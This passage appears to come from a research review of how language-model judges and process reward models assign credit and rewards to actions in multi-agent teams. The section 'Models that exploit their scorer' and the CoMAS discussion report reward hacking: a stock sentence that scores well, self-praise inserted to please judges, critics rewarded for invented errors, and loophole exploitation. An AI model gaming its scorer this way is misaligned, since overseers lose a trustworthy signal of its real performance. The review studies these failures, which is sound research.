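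The speaker also affects whether a language model objects to a mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If judges react similarly, their verdict on a message could depend on the name attached to it. The experiment is close to the speaker-label test that nobody has yet run on scorers of agents' messages.

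### Experts disagree about the cause

Which step counts as the "decisive step" is partly a convention. Suppose the Planner's flawed plan for the ticket problem leads to an answer of 550, and the Verifier approves it. Correcting either agent's message would save the run. Under the earliest-error rule, the Planner is at fault, but a developer might find it easier to fix the Verifier, which could then catch other bad plans too.

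The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) kept the disagreement instead. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of those single marks may reflect oversights, but others reflect different ideas of a good approach. For example, one expert may expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

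In and colleagues then compared the models' rankings of faulty steps with the experts' marks, using a measure that equals 1 when the steps marked by the most experts come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One, against 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on systems designed by an algorithm, against 0.31. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. The benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since the study also tested newer models, and newer models do better on Who&When's single labels too.

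### Reading a log and rerunning it

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but their methods only read the log. DeFA also prompts a model to predict how the corrected run would go. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs in failed runs. In MAST, for example, verification failures are also common in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers restore the run at the disputed step, change only the history that the agent receives, and let the run continue, much as C3 does when it replaces a message.

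Restoring a run that uses tools requires saving more than its text and files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The copies all agreed with each other, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The departures stopped once they also saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. The final grades never changed in any version of the test, so the effect of these departures on attribution is unknown.

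Attribution scores are also weak evidence of how a reward model would perform in a search. Most of the tested methods prompt a language model to name a step. AgenTracer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 failed runs with step labels, but that model also writes out its reasoning and names a step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares AgenTracer with a signal called "progress advantage" on the 184 runs from Who&When. All of these runs failed, so a method can do well on them without being able to tell a promising partial transcript from a hopeless one.

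## Language-model judges that reward each action

A language model that can name the faulty step in a transcript can also grade every action in it. Developers can use these grades as rewards, which gives each agent its own feedback without rerunning the team. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained two kinds of three-agent team with MAPPA, a method of this type. Both improved after training, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from grading each action. Agents trained this way can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

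### How the coach scores an action

MAPPA's judge is a "coach", a large general-purpose model. For each action, it receives the agent's role and input, the action, and any tool output, such as an error message. It returns a score from 0 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. For the last action of the last agent, the coach also receives the correct answer or the measured accuracy of the team's predictions.

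Every agent has its own weights and learns from the scores of its own actions. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, compares each action with the average of the whole batch, so it doesn't need several answers to the same input as GRPO does. Leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, the quantity it compares is

return of action t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r is the coach's score and T is the agent's last action in the run. Because no score is negative, this sum favours agents that take more turns. A single action scored 0.8 has a return of 0.8, while the first of three actions scored 0.5 each has a return of 1.5. In one of the mathematics teams, the agent that runs code made many more tool calls as training went on. Li, Ren and Yan interpret this as learning to use tools better, but the sum may also have encouraged it.

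The coach grades the quality of an agent's work rather than its value to the team. In one published example, an agent has to count the rectangles inscribed in a regular twelve-sided figure. It notices that the diagonals of such a rectangle are diameters of the circumscribed circle, wrongly assumes that they must be perpendicular, and disproves this with an example. It then abandons the diameters and gets stuck. The coach gave the message 0.8, mainly because the agent tested and corrected its own assumption. A PRM trained on the team's success rate might have scored it much lower, because the next agent has to start almost from scratch.

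### The missing file

The second team works on data-science tasks. A Data Engineer prepares the data and saves it in files, including X_test.pkl, which holds the test cases. A Modeler trains a predictive model and saves it as model.pkl. An Analyst loads X_test.pkl and model.pkl and writes the predictions.

Suppose the Data Engineer forgets to save X_test.pkl. The Analyst's code then crashes with a "file not found" error, although the Analyst did nothing wrong. A scorer that saw only the Analyst's action and the crash would probably penalise the wrong agent. The coach also receives a list of the files that earlier agents saved, and its prompt explains how to use it:

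| What the coach finds | Agent at fault |
|---|---|
| X_test.pkl is missing | Data Engineer |
| model.pkl is missing | Modeler |
| Both files exist, but the Analyst's code fails | Analyst |

The researchers therefore solved this credit problem themselves and wrote the solution into the prompt. This works because the pipeline has fixed roles and each agent must pass a particular file to the next. When a Planner gives a Solver a vague plan, there is no missing file to show which agent was at fault.

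The prompt doesn't fully protect the Analyst either. Its scoring guide gives 2 or 3 points to code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure, only slightly more than the 0 or 1 for producing nothing useful.

The coach can also find errors that no rule describes. In a stroke-prediction task, the Data Engineer listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so its code silently dropped the new columns. A syntax check wouldn't catch this, but the coach did and gave the action a score of 0.6.

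### Gains over untrained teams

The mathematics team consists of a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier. Li, Ren and Yan trained it on 512 older AIME problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They tested it on the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and on 32 from the AMC, a somewhat easier competition. The figures are percentages of correct answers over four attempts per problem:

| Agents' model | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
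|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9 | 78.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2 | 29.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1 | 85.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2 | 66.7 | 17.5 |

The researchers evaluated a checkpoint, or saved version of the agents, every 4 training steps, about 26 times in a 106-step run. They reported the best checkpoint's result on each test, which they acknowledge may overstate the gains.

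With 30 problems and four attempts at each, chance alone can give a single result a standard error of up to 4 or 5 points. Even if training had changed nothing, the best of 26 results would on average be about two standard errors above the true accuracy. Choosing the best checkpoint could therefore account for the gains of 5.0 and 7.8 points, but hardly for those of 17.2 and 17.5.

The larger gains still don't establish that grading each action caused them. Neither experiment includes a team trained with the same algorithm on the final result alone, so the only comparison is with untrained agents. In the CoSIR experiments, which did include such a team, training on the final result alone produced part of the improvement over untrained agents.

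Some of the gain may also come from agents learning to write shorter messages. Each agent can write at most 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and the coach is prompted to check whether the agent stayed within the limit. All three Qwen3-4B agents wrote shorter messages as training progressed. A tight limit may have inflated C3's advantage in the same way.

In another test, each agent received only the previous agent's output. The untrained Qwen3-4B team solved 37.5% of the AIME problems, and training raised this to 43.3%. On AMC, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.6%. Both gains are small enough that choosing the best checkpoint could explain them.

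### Higher scores for one type of task

For the data-science team, Li, Ren and Yan used 64 tasks for training and only six for testing. Four of the six are classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will have a stroke, and two are regression tasks, which ask for a number. The researchers report success rates, which correspond to these numbers of successful runs:

| Type of task | Before training | After 11 passes (best) | After 21 passes |
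|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, out of 16 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression, out of 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All runs, out of 24 | 12 | 16 | 14 |

The headline gain of 16.7 points is four more successful runs out of 24. The abstract also reports that quality improved by up to 47%, which is the drop in average regression error from 23.2% to 12.3% when every failed run is counted as a 50% error. Among successful runs, the error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%.

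Classification success later fell from 56.2% back to 43.8%, while regression results held steady or improved. The researchers found that the coach had scored actions on regression tasks 0.51 to 1.80 points higher than actions on classification tasks, depending on the agent and the stage of training. They hypothesise that the agents learned to exploit this scoring bias and specialised in regression.

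The evidence for that is weak. The fall is two runs out of 16, and the researchers measured it from a peak they had picked from dozens of checkpoints, so some decline was likely anyway. The higher scores may also have been partly deserved, since the team succeeded more often on regression even before training.

There is a theoretical objection too. An agent can't choose its task, so if the coach adds a point to every action on a regression task, good and bad actions benefit equally. The bonus makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. It would cause specialisation only if it depended on what the agents did, for example if the coach rewarded habits that help with regression but hurt classification.

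Part of the gap may come from the coach's prompt, which caps the Analyst's score according to the quality of the predictions. In a classification task, giving every case the same prediction is no better than guessing, so the score is capped at 3. In a regression task, the score can be as high as 8 if the error is between 10% and 25% of the range of values. Always predicting the average can keep the error that low if the values typically differ from their average by no more than 20% of the range. This could explain some of the Analyst's gap but not the Data Engineer's, which grew from 1.15 to 1.67 points during training.

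Li, Ren and Yan note that the coach judges each action in isolation and can't detect such an imbalance. They propose two changes, neither of which they tested. The first is to give the coach a record of its past scores. The second is to add another kind of score, for which the coach would work backwards from the final result and explain in words how much each agent contributed.

### Models that exploit their scorer

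Stronger evidence that models can learn to exploit a scorer comes from training single models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. One of the PRMs was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Venkataramani and colleagues used to guide teams. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That response scored well because this PRM penalizes wrong steps, and a sentence without mathematics has no wrong steps to penalize.

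Training with a Skywork PRM that predicts success raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. This time, the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The setup made this kind of failure more likely, because a small model solves so few AIME problems that training has hardly any correct solutions to reinforce.

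LLM judges have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model's responses collapsed into short opening phrases, which the judge accepted even though it had a reference solution. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a terminal or website would return. The model learned to insert praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

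Removing one exploit may lead to another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, some models learned to write empty or nonsensical answers. In a further run, these answers disappeared, but the model packed its whole solution into one long step.

The decline can also be gradual. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's scores for a single agent kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the agent drifting away from the behaviour the PRM was trained on. Training the agent can therefore create an input shift even when there was none at the start.

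A flaw in the judge does no harm if the model never finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) tested a judge built to accept any answer without a box around it. In one run, the model began to exploit this flaw after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. Agents in a team write more varied text than a lone solver, which might help them find more loopholes, but this is a guess.

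Two remedies have some support. The Qwen Team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check the prediction exactly, which self-praise can't influence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained with non-reasoning judges got high scores from their own judge but poor ones from a stronger judge, while models trained with reasoning judges did well under both. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and a trick that fooled both judges would look like real improvement.

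None of these experiments trained a team. MAPPA's coach has some protection against exploitation because it receives tool output and can check a claim such as "all files saved". It cannot check a plan or a criticism in the same way. Between the 11th and 21st passes, the Data Engineer's average score rose from 5.09 to 5.60 while the team's successes fell from 16 to 14. Exploitation could produce this pattern, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance.

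### Agents that judge each other

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, did train a team with rewards from a judge, and the agents themselves took turns as that judge. One agent proposes a solution, a second criticises it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 (the critic found a fatal mistake) to 3 (the solution is right and the criticism wrong or unhelpful). The rewards are

solver's reward = (score − 1) / 2

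critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The reward calculation doesn't use a reference answer. If the solver correctly answers 410 on the ticket problem and the critic reports no error, the critic gets 0. If the critic invents an error and the scoring agent believes it, the critic gets 1 and the solver gets 0. The critic's reward therefore depends on persuading the scoring agent. The scoring agent has no incentive to be accurate, because its own reward depends only on using the right format.

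Xue and colleagues nevertheless report that this opposition between solver and critic prevents reward hacking and collapse. They trained four agents, all based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest gain over the untrained versions was 19.8 points in one setup and between 2.2 and 6.1 points in three others. An invented error may be harder to defend when another agent can check the arithmetic than in work that nobody can check.

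There is less evidence on whether confident or agreeing agents sway a judge. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) examined teams in which a Judge and a Critic discuss two answers before giving a verdict. In one example, the Judge's reasoning cited a misleading statement about majority opinion that had been added to the question. In another, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. These agents aren't judging a team's work, and the pressure comes from the prompt rather than from another agent, so neither example shows how a coach would score a Verifier that confidently agrees with a wrong Solver.

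### One yes-or-no question per step

A cheaper kind of judge answers only yes or no. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used a closed model called Jev 1.13, which returns a probability for each question. Their method, DM-PRM, asks whether each step made progress towards completing the task. The model sees the full log and is told whether the attempt succeeded. With p as the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

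credit = (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps from eight attempts at the same task. The program adds this credit, times a weight, to the advantage from the final result. It can therefore distinguish useful steps from useless ones even when all eight attempts fail. That happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

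Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the credit. Unlike the MAPPA experiments, theirs include a control that learns from the result alone, which is GRPO. GiGPO and GraphGPO also give credit to steps, but they derive it from the results of attempts that passed through the same situation. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
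|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

Most of the WebShop test goals also appear in training, but GRPO with DM-PRM still outperformed GRPO alone on a separate set of unseen goals.

Replacing the model with a simple rule failed. The rule gave 1 to every valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 to the rest. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping the task. After 60 rounds of training, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from one run.

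WebShop shows how differences in a judge's average scores can mislead an agent even when each score is reasonable. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching scored 0.46. Comparing all steps together would have taught the agent to keep searching instead of buying, although it can't succeed without a purchase. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The imbalance affects what the agent learns because it chooses between searching and buying, whereas a MAPPA agent can't choose between regression and classification.

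A team could use the same correction to compare a Verifier's messages only with other Verifier messages, but Fan and colleagues didn't try this. ALFWorld and WebShop each involve a single agent. Multi-agent transcripts appear only in a cost comparison, which includes logs from Who&When. In that comparison, a leading LLM judge costs tens to hundreds of times more than the decision model.
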